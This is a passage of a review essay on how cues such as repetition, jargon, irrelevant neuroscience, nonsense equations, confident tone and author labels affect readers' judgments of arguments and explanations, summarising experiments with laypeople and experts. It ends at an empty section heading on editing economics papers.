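knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G.

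Suppose that K is 0.9, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2. The share of "true" answers then rises from 5.5% to 6% if knowledge comes first, and from 14.5% to 24% if fluency comes first. The models therefore differ most for statements people firmly know to be false. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes that conclusion. The reanalysis merges F and G in the knowledge-first model because both lead to the answer "true" and so cannot be estimated separately. It also allows that people may find it harder to refute a falsehood than to confirm a truth. With these changes, the two models performed about equally well on seven earlier data sets, so the older evidence could not settle the question.

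Two new experiments were meant to settle whether the knowledge-first or the fluency-first model better explains the effect of repetition. In the first, 198 people judged statements that were true, false but plausible, or false and implausible. The effect of repetition was 0.37 for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these answers well, and the fluency-first model fitted them badly.

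In the second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg saw a hint before each statement. Some hints were useful, such as a reminder that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not, and others were irrelevant. Useful hints made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted the data better than the other model, though this time neither fitted well.

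Knowledge seems to partly protect people from the effect of repetition. Repetition makes even claims they find absurd more believable, though less so than other claims, and knowing the relevant fact does not reliably remove the effect. The models differ on the order of two mental steps, but neither implies that experts are immune.

### From statements to arguments

Repetition makes statements seem somewhat truer in most of the conditions researchers have tried. The evidence that typeface or colour contrast does the same is weak, and there is no good evidence that ugly type improves reasoning.

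An argument gives readers premises and steps that may or may not lead to the conclusion, whereas someone who does not know whether a single trivia statement is true can only consult memory or guess. Repetition could still affect judgments of arguments, because a paper typically states its main claim in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, and paraphrase does not seem to weaken the effect. But reviewers are supposed to judge the claim from the first page on, and people who judged a statement when they first saw it showed hardly any effect of repetition soon afterwards.

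None of these experiments tested whether ease hides a gap between premises and conclusion, which would take both valid and invalid arguments.

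## Experiments on jargon, equations and scientific decoration

Technical vocabulary makes a text harder to read for anyone outside the field. If readers judged explanations only by how easy they were to read, jargon would count against them, much as needlessly long words counted against the applicants in Oppenheimer's experiments. Some researchers have found that jargon harms explanations, but others have found that it helps. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, noticed that researchers who found a benefit had usually added jargon to a poor explanation and asked people how satisfying it was. Those who found harm had usually replaced plain words with jargon in a fairly complete explanation and asked how comprehensible it was. In nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people, Cruz and Lombrozo varied all of these factors and then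 looked for the cause of the benefit.

### Jargon in circular and complete explanations

One of their topics was why hard candy gives off light when crushed. A *circular* explanation only restates what it should explain: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A *complete* explanation gives the steps. Crushing the sugar produces static electricity, the static discharges release energy, and whatever absorbs this energy can give it off again as visible light. A *minimal* explanation gives only part of the mechanism.

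The researchers wrote two jargon versions of each explanation. In the first, they added terms to the plain text, so that the circular explanation included the phrases "charged leptons collide" and "in the form of electromagnetic waves". Electrons are charged leptons, and all visible light consists of electromagnetic waves, so even a reader who knows the terms learns very little from the additions. In the second, they replaced plain words with jargon and kept the length about the same. Each participant read three explanations on different topics and rated them from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings without jargon and the change (b) that came with each kind of jargon.

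| | Circular | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction without jargon | 2.81 | 3.91 | 4.40 |
| Change with added jargon | +0.68 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Change with replacement jargon | +0.40 | −0.31 | −0.39 |
| Comprehensibility without jargon | 4.25 | 4.82 | 5.23 |
| Change with added jargon | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| Change with replacement jargon | −0.48 | −0.94 | −0.83 |

Chance could easily account for the three smallest changes (−0.02, −0.08 and −0.10). Added jargon therefore made circular explanations more satisfying but not the others. Circular explanations with jargon still satisfied readers less than complete ones, but the gap was smaller. In a later experiment, 1,014 people read either circular or complete explanations, and added jargon raised satisfaction with the circular ones by 0.80 points but did not change satisfaction with the complete ones.

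Jargon raised only the ratings of circular explanations, which made them harder to tell from complete ones. This is worse than a general leniency towards technical writing, which would raise the ratings of both.

### Filling the gap

Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice when a circular explanation leaves out a step, and assume that a technical term in its place names the missing step. One of the circular explanations attributes bladder cancer to scented candles, by way of changes to "base excision repair". A reader who has never heard of base excision repair may assume that it links the candles to the cancer. A complete explanation has no missing step for jargon to appear to supply.

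To test this, the researchers asked people to what extent each explanation had gaps. Added jargon reduced the gaps people perceived in circular explanations, and had a weaker effect on complete ones. The researchers also ran a *mediation analysis*, which splits an effect into a part that accompanies a change in a third measure and a part that does not. For circular explanations, 0.48 points of the gain in satisfaction accompanied a drop in perceived gaps, and 0.37 points did not. For complete explanations, the part that accompanied a change in perceived gaps was indistinguishable from zero.

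Mediation results like these are consistent with the account but don't prove it. People rated the gaps and their satisfaction one after the other on the same page, and someone who liked an explanation for an unrelated reason might also have reported fewer gaps in it.

Jargon could also work as an authority cue, by making the writer seem like an expert. It raised people's estimates of the writer's expertise for both circular and complete explanations, but it raised satisfaction only for the circular ones, so perceived expertise alone does not explain the result. Perceived expertise may still have contributed, since it rose more for circular explanations.

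Readers didn't need to understand the terms, either. In one experiment, Cruz and Lombrozo scrambled the letters of the real jargon, so that "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". In another, they presented the explanations as social media posts with invented terms such as "bensatonicity". Readers still found circular explanations more satisfying with these words than without them, and this time nearly all of the gain was associated with perceiving fewer gaps in the explanations. The gains were smaller than with real jargon, at about 0.4 and 0.3 points, perhaps because some readers had met the real terms before.

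### Why a harder text can impress more

When jargon replaced plain words in circular explanations, readers found the explanations 0.48 points less comprehensible but 0.40 points more satisfying. Jargon makes an explanation less fluent, but it also makes it look as if someone has worked out the missing step, and when the gap is visible, the second effect can outweigh the first. Complete explanations have no such gap, and replacing their plain words with jargon lowered satisfaction by 0.39 points. The lack of a gap may also explain why long words did so badly in Oppenheimer's experiments.

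Jargon can make prose less smooth while making the structure look more complete, so "polish" covers more than one quality. An editor who replaces technical terms with everyday ones makes a paper easier to read, but may also expose a missing step that the terms hid. Adding jargon helps an author with lay readers only when the argument has a gap. Jargon therefore misleads these readers about the quality of an argument if people who write weak papers know or discover that it works.

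A reader can find an explanation satisfying without becoming much surer that it is true. The research on neuroscience suggests that *credence*, the degree to which a reader believes a claim, changes less than satisfaction does.

The higher ratings need not be irrational either. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that a layperson may treat an unknown term as a placeholder for knowledge that specialists have. In their first three experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true, which is sensible. A reviewer is in a different position, as the expert whom others consult. Cruz and Lombrozo also warn that language models could learn the preference for jargon from their training data and add it by default.

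### Making readers explain it themselves

If jargon works by hiding what an explanation leaves out, it should have less effect once readers have encountered the gap. In one experiment, people rated their satisfaction with an explanation before and after answering a question about it. They had to spend at least 30 seconds on the question, and only the complete explanation contained the answer. For the scented candles, they had to say how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. Among people who read circular explanations, the advantage of jargon fell from about 0.95 points before the question to 0.55 after it. Among those who read complete explanations, jargon made little difference either time.

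In another experiment, 512 people rated circular explanations, wrote their own, and then rated the originals again. The advantage of jargon fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5, mostly because ratings of the explanations with jargon fell by 0.42. Ratings of those without it rose by 0.13. Some of the change may have come from rating the explanations a second time, since no group did so without writing in between. Both exercises reduced the effect by about half.

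Writing an explanation also changed how people rated their own ability. Before writing, they expected to explain a phenomenon better if the text they had read contained jargon, but most of this extra confidence was gone after they wrote. Only 22% of the explanations people wrote after reading jargon contained any jargon.

Cruz and Lombrozo then showed the explanations to 421 new readers. They rated explanations that kept the jargon 0.92 points higher for quality than explanations based on plain texts, and rated those that dropped it about the same as the plain-text ones. Jargon could thus impress new readers even when the person repeating it had probably not understood it. But the writers were not randomly assigned to keep or drop the jargon, and those who kept it may also have written more carefully.

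An exploratory analysis also compared the new ratings with the writers' expectations. Among people who had read jargon but not reproduced it, expectations before writing did not reliably correlate with the scores their explanations later received (r = 0.06), while expectations after writing correlated weakly (r = 0.16). Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that people who read jargon would overrate their own explanations, but participants in every condition underrated theirs.

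All of this evidence comes from laypeople who read one or a few sentences on one of five topics. A reviewer could also explain a step in their own words with little effort, though specialists may notice gaps without doing so.

### A nonsense equation

Equations are an extreme case of technical content, because many readers cannot pronounce them. Kimmo Eriksson, who had moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career, suspected that social scientists were too much in awe of mathematics. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested this on 200 American adults, recruited online, who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research.

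The participants judged the abstracts of two real papers from good journals. One described food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other described how a criminal record affects the job prospects of black and white applicants. Eriksson chose one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence at the end from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. Participants rated the quality of each paper's research from 0 to 100.

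| Field of degree | Gain from the equation | Standard deviation | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and other fields | 13.9 | 23.3 | 31 |
| Humanities and social science | 6.6 | 21.2 | 84 |
| Medicine | 3.0 | 16.0 | 16 |
| Mathematics, science and technology | −1.3 | 19.2 | 69 |
| All fields together | 4.7 | 21.0 | 200 |

The overall gain of 4.7 points is statistically significant but small, at less than a quarter of the standard deviation. Many individuals rated the abstract with the equation lower. The fields differed by more than chance would easily explain, although the medical group is too small to support any conclusion. The figure for mathematics, science and technology has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −6 to 3, so the equation may have had no effect on these readers or may have impressed them slightly.

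Experience of reading research did not reduce the equation's effect. People who had read over 100 reports were at least as impressed by it as those who had read 10 to 100. Training in mathematics is the obvious explanation for the difference between the fields, but Eriksson did not test it, and people who choose mathematics differ from people who choose education in other ways.

The experiment was quite unlike peer review. Only 12% of the participants had doctorates, and the rest had master's degrees. They earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work and saw only abstracts. Someone who reads only an abstract may reasonably suppose that the full paper explains the model, which would be another case of assuming that something unfamiliar fills a gap. Both abstracts also came from well-cited papers, so the experiment cannot show whether equations make it harder to tell good research from bad.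 The added equation was nonsense, whereas the mathematics in much published mathiness may be valid but only loosely connected to the claim.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Much more research has examined the effect of adding neuroscience to psychological explanations. It began with Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), whose materials Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) describe in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. One item concerned the "curse of knowledge", the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Half of the explanations also cited brain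 scans to attribute the curse to frontal-lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. This does not improve the explanations, because knowing where something happens in the brain does not tell us why.

Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, so an introductory course did not prevent the effect. The added neuroscience did not raise experts' ratings of the bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of the good ones.

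Later experiments found the same effect on laypeople. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the experiment five times with bad explanations, and adding neuroscience raised their average rating each time. Combining these results with the original gives a gain of 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.57.

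Väth and colleagues ran a preregistered version of the original study online with 430 people, ranging from those without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Adding neuroscience to explanations again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, and experts gave those explanations lower ratings. But it did not reliably raise ratings of bad explanations more than good ones. This suggests that neuroscience leads lay readers to rate both more highly, whereas in the original study it made them worse at telling the two apart. Väth and colleagues had hoped for 1,000 people, so the sample may have been too small to settle this.

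They had also run a simpler experiment in their lectures from 2008 to 2022, in which 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the bad one, which went from −0.04 to 0.07. The difference between the two shrank from 0.87 points to 0.21, even though the students did not show the usual preference for explanations with neuroscience.

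This result comes from a single item, the curse of knowledge, and may not hold for other phenomena. In the online study, which used 18 phenomena, ratings varied about as much from one phenomenon to another as between good and bad explanations. This variation is a reason for caution about every experiment in this area that uses only a few texts, including Eriksson's, which used two abstracts.

Some online ratings were also surprisingly high. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones explained nothing. Even some experts gave the bad explanations two or three points.

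A meta-analysis of 60 experiments, cited by Väth and colleagues, found that neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople's judgments. It raised their ratings of satisfaction, quality or understanding (g = 0.28) more than their agreement with the conclusion (g = 0.09), though this comparison was not planned in advance. Length does not seem to be the cause, since several studies have ruled it out. Hopkins and colleagues found that people also prefer explanations in other sciences when these refer to a more basic science, even irrelevantly. Part of the appeal may therefore be that such explanations seem to offer a deeper cause, whether or not they use technical terms.

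### Brain images and simple charts

The evidence that pictures make arguments more convincing is weaker than the evidence for words. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 students short articles about invented brain-imaging studies. One article claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Students agreed more strongly that the scientific reasoning made sense when the article came with a picture of a brain than when it came with a bar graph or no picture. Adding a bar graph did not raise this rating.

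A second experiment compared the brain picture with an equally colourful map of brain activity, to rule out visual complexity as the cause. The difference (d = 0.20) is not significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test. In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article headed "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". Those who saw a brain picture agreed more that scans can serve as lie detectors (d = 0.40).

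Michael and colleagues wanted to build on this finding but had trouble reproducing it, so they repeated the third experiment ten times with 1,971 people in total. When they combined their data with the original data, the picture raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original experiment. In *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* (2013), Farah and Hook also found little support for the idea that brain images are unusually influential. The ten replications did not cover McCabe and Castel's first experiment, in which each student judged the quality of the reasoning and could compare articles with and without pictures.

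In 2014, Tal and Wansink reported that adding a trivial bar chart to a claim about a drug makes people more likely to believe the drug works. Their participants read that the drug cut the share of people who caught a cold from 87% to 47%. Ten of the 31 people who saw only the text doubted that the drug worked, compared with one of the 29 who also saw the two percentages in a bar chart. Tal and Wansink concluded that charts persuade because people associate them with science.

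Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected that the chart might simply have helped people grasp the numbers. They ran four replications with 623 people in all, and also asked participants how many of 20 people who would otherwise catch a cold would still catch it with the drug. The chart did not make the drug more convincing. In the first replication, 87% of those who saw it believed the drug worked, against 90% of those who did not. The chart seemed to help people understand the numbers slightly. It reduced the average error by about a third in the first replication, but in the next two the benefit was smaller and could have been due to chance.

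Journals have retracted several of Wansink's other papers, which is another reason to distrust the original result. The chart paper was not among them when Discover reported the retractions in *Three Years Later, Coauthor of “Blinded with Science” Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions*.

A sentence about the frontal lobe seems to impress people, while a picture of it does not. Michael and colleagues suggest that the BBC article already contained so much neuroscience that a picture could add little. The gap-filling account fits this, since the picture supplied no step missing from the text, and the bar chart repeated two numbers already given there. The results may also differ because the experiments on neuroscience text mostly measured satisfaction, while the replications with pictures and charts measured belief, which seems harder to change.

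Tal and Wansink also reported that a chemical formula, C₂₁H₂₉FO₅, increased belief in a drug. Dragicevic and Jansen did not retest this. A formula is closer to jargon than a bar chart is, because most people can read a two-bar chart but very few can tell from a formula what the molecule does.

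## Experiments on confident tone and source labels

Jargon made writers seem more expert, but that alone did not make their explanations more satisfying. A source can also seem expert because it sounds confident or because a label identifies it. Researchers have studied confidence mostly in predictions, testimony and advice, and have only recently tested source labels on arguments with known flaws.

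### The confidence heuristic

The *confidence heuristic* is the rule of thumb that people who sound certain know what they are talking about. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers, who had each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate estimates that matched the results reasonably well, and the other gave extreme ones. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), there were 24 stocks, and both advisers predicted the same number correctly. Two-thirds of the students still preferred to hire the overconfident one. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students thought each had made.

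Suppose both advisers are right about 18 of the 24 stocks, but one always claims to be 75% sure and the other 95%. A standard way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if not. The moderate adviser's average penalty is 0.19 and the extreme adviser's is 0.23. The extreme adviser's forecasts are worse because a client who believes them will bet too much on the six stocks the adviser gets wrong.

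Following the more confident person can still be sensible. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, asked people to match a police-style composite picture of a suspect to one of nine photographs. In a pilot study, people with a good likeness picked the right face 73% of the time, and were 71% confident on average when they did. Those with a poor likeness nearly always picked a wrong face, with an average confidence of 38%, so confidence was a valid cue. In the main experiments, two people with a shared financial interest conferred before choosing, and only one of them had strong evidence. The results supported the idea that better evidence makes people more confident, and that greater confidence gives them more influence over their partner. Instant messages worked about as well as talking face to face, so words alone can convey confidence.

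The shared interest matters because people with nothing to gain from misleading each other tend to express about as much confidence as they feel. A used-car dealer or an author who wants a paper accepted has other reasons to sound sure.

In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) had 503 people judge news headlines. Confidence in a particular judgment was associated with greater accuracy, but confidence in one's abilities in general was associated with lower accuracy. A writer who sounds equally sure of everything may be showing only this general confidence.

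### When confidence backfires

A source is *well calibrated* if it is confident when right and unsure when wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested how people judge a confident witness who turns out to be badly calibrated, in two experiments described by Jarrett (2007) in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read a trial transcript in which the key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. The students found the sure witness more credible, but when the transcript also showed the witness getting a time wrong by an hour and a half, they found the uncertain witness more credible. In the second, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They found the confident witness more credible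 until they learned that both had made a mistake about something else that day, and then they found the uncertain witness more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) conclude that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about a source's calibration. Young children seem not to use such evidence. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated sources, but children aged five and six did not.

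Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether the penalty depends on feedback. In their second study, 377 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of five people from head-and-shoulders photographs and could win prizes for accuracy. An adviser who had supposedly seen full-body pictures then suggested a ten-pound range. The researchers varied whether the adviser was always right or always wrong, and whether the adviser claimed to be about 95% or about 30% confident. Some participants learned after each photograph how close the adviser had been, some never did, and some could find out by giving up one lottery ticket. Each photograph could earn them at most two tickets.

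The table shows the adviser's influence, meaning how far people moved from their first guess towards the advice. A value of 1 means they adopted the advice completely.

| Feedback about the adviser | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When feedback was free, advisers' accuracy mattered much more than their confidence (0.82 for accurate advisers, 0.53 for inaccurate ones), and chance could explain the difference between confident and cautious advisers. Without feedback, people followed accurate and inaccurate advisers equally, and confidence made a large difference.

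Being confident and wrong hurt advisers' credibility ratings more than it affected whether participants followed their advice. Of two advisers who were always wrong, participants with free feedback rated the confident one 2.39 for credibility and the cautious one 2.98, but they did not reliably follow the confident one less.

The group that had to pay for feedback is the closest to a reviewer, who can check a proof but needs several days to do it. Only 35% of people with a confident adviser ever paid to check, compared with 53% of those with a cautious one, so confidence discouraged the checking that could have shown it was unjustified. Among people who never paid, the confident adviser had about twice the influence of the cautious one (0.83 against 0.42), while among those who did pay, confidence made no difference. These influence results are weaker evidence than the difference in checking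 rates, because people chose whether to pay.

People do not always penalize a confident person, even after clear feedback that the person performed poorly. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, had 444 people choose one of two candidates as a partner for a task that involved reading emotions from faces. Half read statements in which one candidate said he had done better than the vast majority in a practice round and the other said he had probably scored below average. The other half watched videos in which both candidates gave only background information, but one sprawled and spoke firmly while the other hunched and spoke softly. At first, just over two-thirds of each group chose the confident candidate. After everyone learned that both candidates had scored below average, 60% of those who read the statements chose the cautious candidate, but 67%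 of those who watched the videos still chose the confident one. A repetition with 201 people gave nearly the same result.

The researchers attribute this to *plausible deniability*. Leaning back in a chair, unlike claiming to be better than most, doesn't assert anything that a score can refute. When they tied the body language clearly to a claim about performance, the advantage disappeared. Assertive prose may be more like the posture than the written boast, since "clearly" and "it follows that" rarely commit an author to a probability that anyone could check. None of these experiments tested whether it is.

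### Hedging and stated uncertainty

In three experiments by Karmarkar and Tormala (2010), non-experts persuaded consumers more when they expressed certainty, while experts persuaded them more when they expressed uncertainty. Karmarkar and Tormala proposed that an expert who admits doubt surprises people, who then take more interest in the message.

Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated one of these experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people. They did not reproduce the earlier finding that experts are more persuasive when they express uncertainty. Certainty made the expert more persuasive (d = 0.28, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52), while its effect for the non-expert could be due to chance (d = 0.10, −0.10 to 0.34). The combined effect was d = 0.18. Honest hedging therefore seems to make a source slightly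 less persuasive on average, and there is no good evidence that it helps experts.

How much admitting doubt harms an author's standing may depend on the wording. In experiments on leaders facing a choice, Løhre (2020) found that people thought much less of leaders who expressed personal uncertainty than of leaders who described the situation as uncertain (d = 0.97). But participants said they preferred leaders who honestly reported either kind of uncertainty to leaders who played it down. By this finding, "the data do not settle the question" should harm an author less than "we are not sure", even when both describe the same gap in the evidence.

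Some readers may distrust high confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. This preference disappeared in situations where an adviser could be certain, so these people seem to distrust only confidence that the situation cannot justify. However, Price and Stone found signs that people who enjoy thinking leaned more towards the extreme adviser. The two findings may conflict because enjoying thought is different from reflecting before answering, but it would be premature to assume that thoughtful readers are immune to a confident tone.

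### Labels on sound and fallacious arguments

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) gave people short arguments and varied the label that said who had written them. Unlike advice that is only a number, these arguments gave people something to judge besides the source. They were comments on 48 news articles, taken from a collection in which experts had checked which comments contain a logical fallacy. One comment argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. The other fallacies included hasty generalisations, slippery slopes and false dilemmas.

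The 505 participants, all living in the United States, first read a short introduction to fallacies. They then rated the logic of 32 comments, half of them fallacious, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each participant was randomly assigned to see all 32 comments labeled "human", "AI", "human with AI assistance" or "AI with human assistance", or with no label. People had written every comment with help from AI, so the labels carried no information about quality. Three language models rated the same comments under the same labels.

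| Judge and label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, "human" | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| People, "human with AI assistance" | 3.84 | 3.37 | 0.47 |
| People, "AI with human assistance" | 3.84 | 2.59 | 1.25 |
| People, "AI" | 3.84 | 2.53 | 1.31 |
| People, no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all labels | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2, all labels | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
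| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all labels | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

The figure of 3.84 is the average for all human participants. Their ratings of sound comments hardly varied with the label, but labels that put a human first raised the ratings of fallacious comments by almost a point compared with no label. This shrank the gap between ratings of sound and fallacious comments by about two-thirds. The labels therefore made participants worse at telling the two apart, rather than more lenient towards human authors in general. Jargon has a similar effect on judgments of circular explanations. The participants did not notice that they had become less discerning, since they were about as confident in their ratings under every label.

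The label "human with AI assistance" worked as well as "human", perhaps because participants took it to mean human ideas that AI had polished. The "AI" label made little difference compared with no label, so people seem to have favoured human authors rather than penalised AI. *Label Over Logic?* also cites Gallegos and colleagues (2026), who found that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive.

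Nahar and colleagues think the reassuring labels made people read less carefully. Participants who saw them did finish about three minutes sooner, but that is only six seconds per comment. It is also hard to explain why the group without labels spotted the fallacies best, since many of them must have assumed that ordinary people had written the comments, as readers of news sites usually do. Perhaps an explicit label reassures people in a way that an unspoken assumption does not. The effect is far larger than most in this field, so its size needs confirming in a second experiment.

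No two labels differed reliably in their effect on the models' ratings of logic. That did not make the models better judges than people, since people who saw no labels had a larger gap between their average ratings of sound and fallacious comments than any of the models had. This gap is not quite the same as discrimination, which also depends on how much the ratings scatter. Earlier studies cited by Nahar and colleagues, however, found that authority cues can sway language models acting as judges, and that labels affect how much the models trust a text.

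### Expertise against content

The label "human" gives a source little authority, but a professor's title might give it more. In the exam experiment by Petty and colleagues, the title mattered only to students whom the proposal would not affect. Laypeople may defer to experts too little. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* starts from the observation that people often give experts no more weight than they give people who know no more than they do. According to the paper's title, making people feel ignorant reduces this problem. Readers who realize they can't follow an argument have good reason to ask who wrote it.

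*The Use of Heuristics in Persuasion* (Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin, 2004) examines how people infer a source's expertise from the quality of its arguments. So if people who trust an author also approve of the argument, either judgment may have produced the other.

Harsch and Kendeou (2025), in *The contributions of explanation simplicity and source expertise*, avoid this problem by assigning credentials to the sources. They show people pairs of conflicting scientific explanations and vary each source's expertise and each explanation's simplicity, so a novice's simple explanation can be paired with an expert's complicated one. This compares the influence of credentials with that of simplicity, but not with that of soundness, because the simpler explanation may be wrong.

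### From advice to arguments

Someone who hears only that an adviser is 95% sure of a person's weight has no reasoning to examine, so they have to use the adviser's confidence and can only decide how much to rely on it. An argument also gives people reasoning to judge. Pulford and colleagues note that on problems with demonstrable answers, a person who knows the answer can sometimes convince others by argument without sounding confident. They expect confidence to matter most where reasons are hard to put into words, which is why they chose faces. The large effects of confidence on how people use advice may therefore overstate its effect on readers who can follow a proof, though not on readers who have to take the proof on trust.

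People also get less feedback on arguments than on estimates or testimony. They can check an estimate against the actual weight or stock price, and they can find out that a witness got a time wrong. But an invalid argument can have a true conclusion, so an author whose predictions come true may still have reasoned badly without any later event revealing the mistake.

*Label Over Logic?* avoids both problems by using arguments whose flaws were known in advance. But its arguments were short comments containing textbook fallacies that participants had just learned to look for, whereas finding a gap in a technical paper takes knowledge that a short introduction cannot supply. One of the eight fallacy types was also the appeal to authority itself. The experiments on confidence did not vary the tone of both sound and unsound arguments while keeping the reasoning the same, so they cannot show whether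 an assertive tone makes a flawed step harder to notice or just makes every argument a little more persuasive.

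## Experiments with expert readers

Specialists can check claims that laypeople have to take on trust, so surface cues should influence them less. The experiments with irrelevant neuroscience and the nonsense equation support this, but only for readers with the relevant training. General experience of reading research did not reduce the equation's influence.

The other experiments with experts mostly fit the same pattern, in which expertise protects readers if they have the skill to check the particular claim and the chance to use it. The evidence for this pattern would be stronger if more of the experiments had tested how well readers could tell strong arguments from weak ones, since most measured only average ratings.

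### An actor's lecture

In a 1973 study, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had an actor lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". They presented him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, a pupil of the mathematician John von Neumann. According to the magazine Significance, he based the talk on an article in Scientific American. Armstrong (1980) recounts in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* that the talk consisted of double talk, false logic, contradictions and references to unrelated topics. The actor gave it three times, to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators, and each hour-long talk left 30 minutes for discussion. The audiences described the lecture as clear and stimulating in a questionnaire afterwards, and nobody realised that it was nonsense.

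The listeners were professionals but, as the researchers intended, not game theorists. The researchers' hypothesis, which Knight quotes in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, concerned experienced students "in a new learning situation". The lecture therefore shows little about how specialists judge work in their own field.

The Doctor Fox study shows less about judgment than its fame suggests. Walker points out that over 90% of listeners said the talk had stimulated their thinking, but the researchers never asked whether they had understood it. People can find an entertaining speaker stimulating and still know they have learned nothing. Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the study with the original video and ruled out "educational seduction", the idea that the lecture makes people believe they have learned something significant. The original study also cannot show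 whether audiences would have preferred a talk with real content, because they all heard the same empty one.

A later experiment did vary the content. According to the abstract reprinted in Discover, 207 students watched lectures that differed in how much content they covered and how "seductive" the delivery was, then rated the lecture and took a 26-item test. Students gave higher ratings to lectures with more content when the delivery was flat, but the amount of content made no difference to ratings when the delivery was seductive. Students also scored higher on the test after the seductive lectures, so those lectures deserved some of their higher ratings.

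### Management research in plain words

Armstrong tested whether unintelligible writing also impresses academics within their own discipline. He took the concluding sections of four management articles and wrote an easy version of each, with shorter sentences, simpler words and fewer adverbs and adjectives. For two of the sections he also wrote a difficult version. The readers were 32 management academics at Wharton, New York University and Columbia, over 87% of whom had refereed for journals. Each read one version of every passage, without the author's name, and rated how competent the research was from 1 to 7.

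| Topic of the article | Easy | Original | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and retail growth | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Payments in mail surveys | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Marketing professional services | 3.5 | 3.6 | – |
| When to leave a queue | 2.9 | 4.6 | – |

The academics rated the easy versions significantly lower, and Armstrong concluded that less readable articles impress them. The table doesn't quite support this. In both cases where there was a difficult version, the original scored higher. The passage about queues also accounts for more than half of the total gap between the easy versions and the originals.

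A preference for ordinary academic prose fits the ratings better than a preference for difficulty does. On the readability index Armstrong used, the easy versions suited readers with about 8 to 10 years of schooling and were much easier than even the easiest management journals. Readers may have taken them for the work of an outsider. Armstrong also did the rewriting himself, and some of the adverbs he cut may have been qualifications that a specialist would want. Nobody can check a study from its conclusions alone, so these academics could not use their expertise to judge the research itself.

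### Editing economics papers

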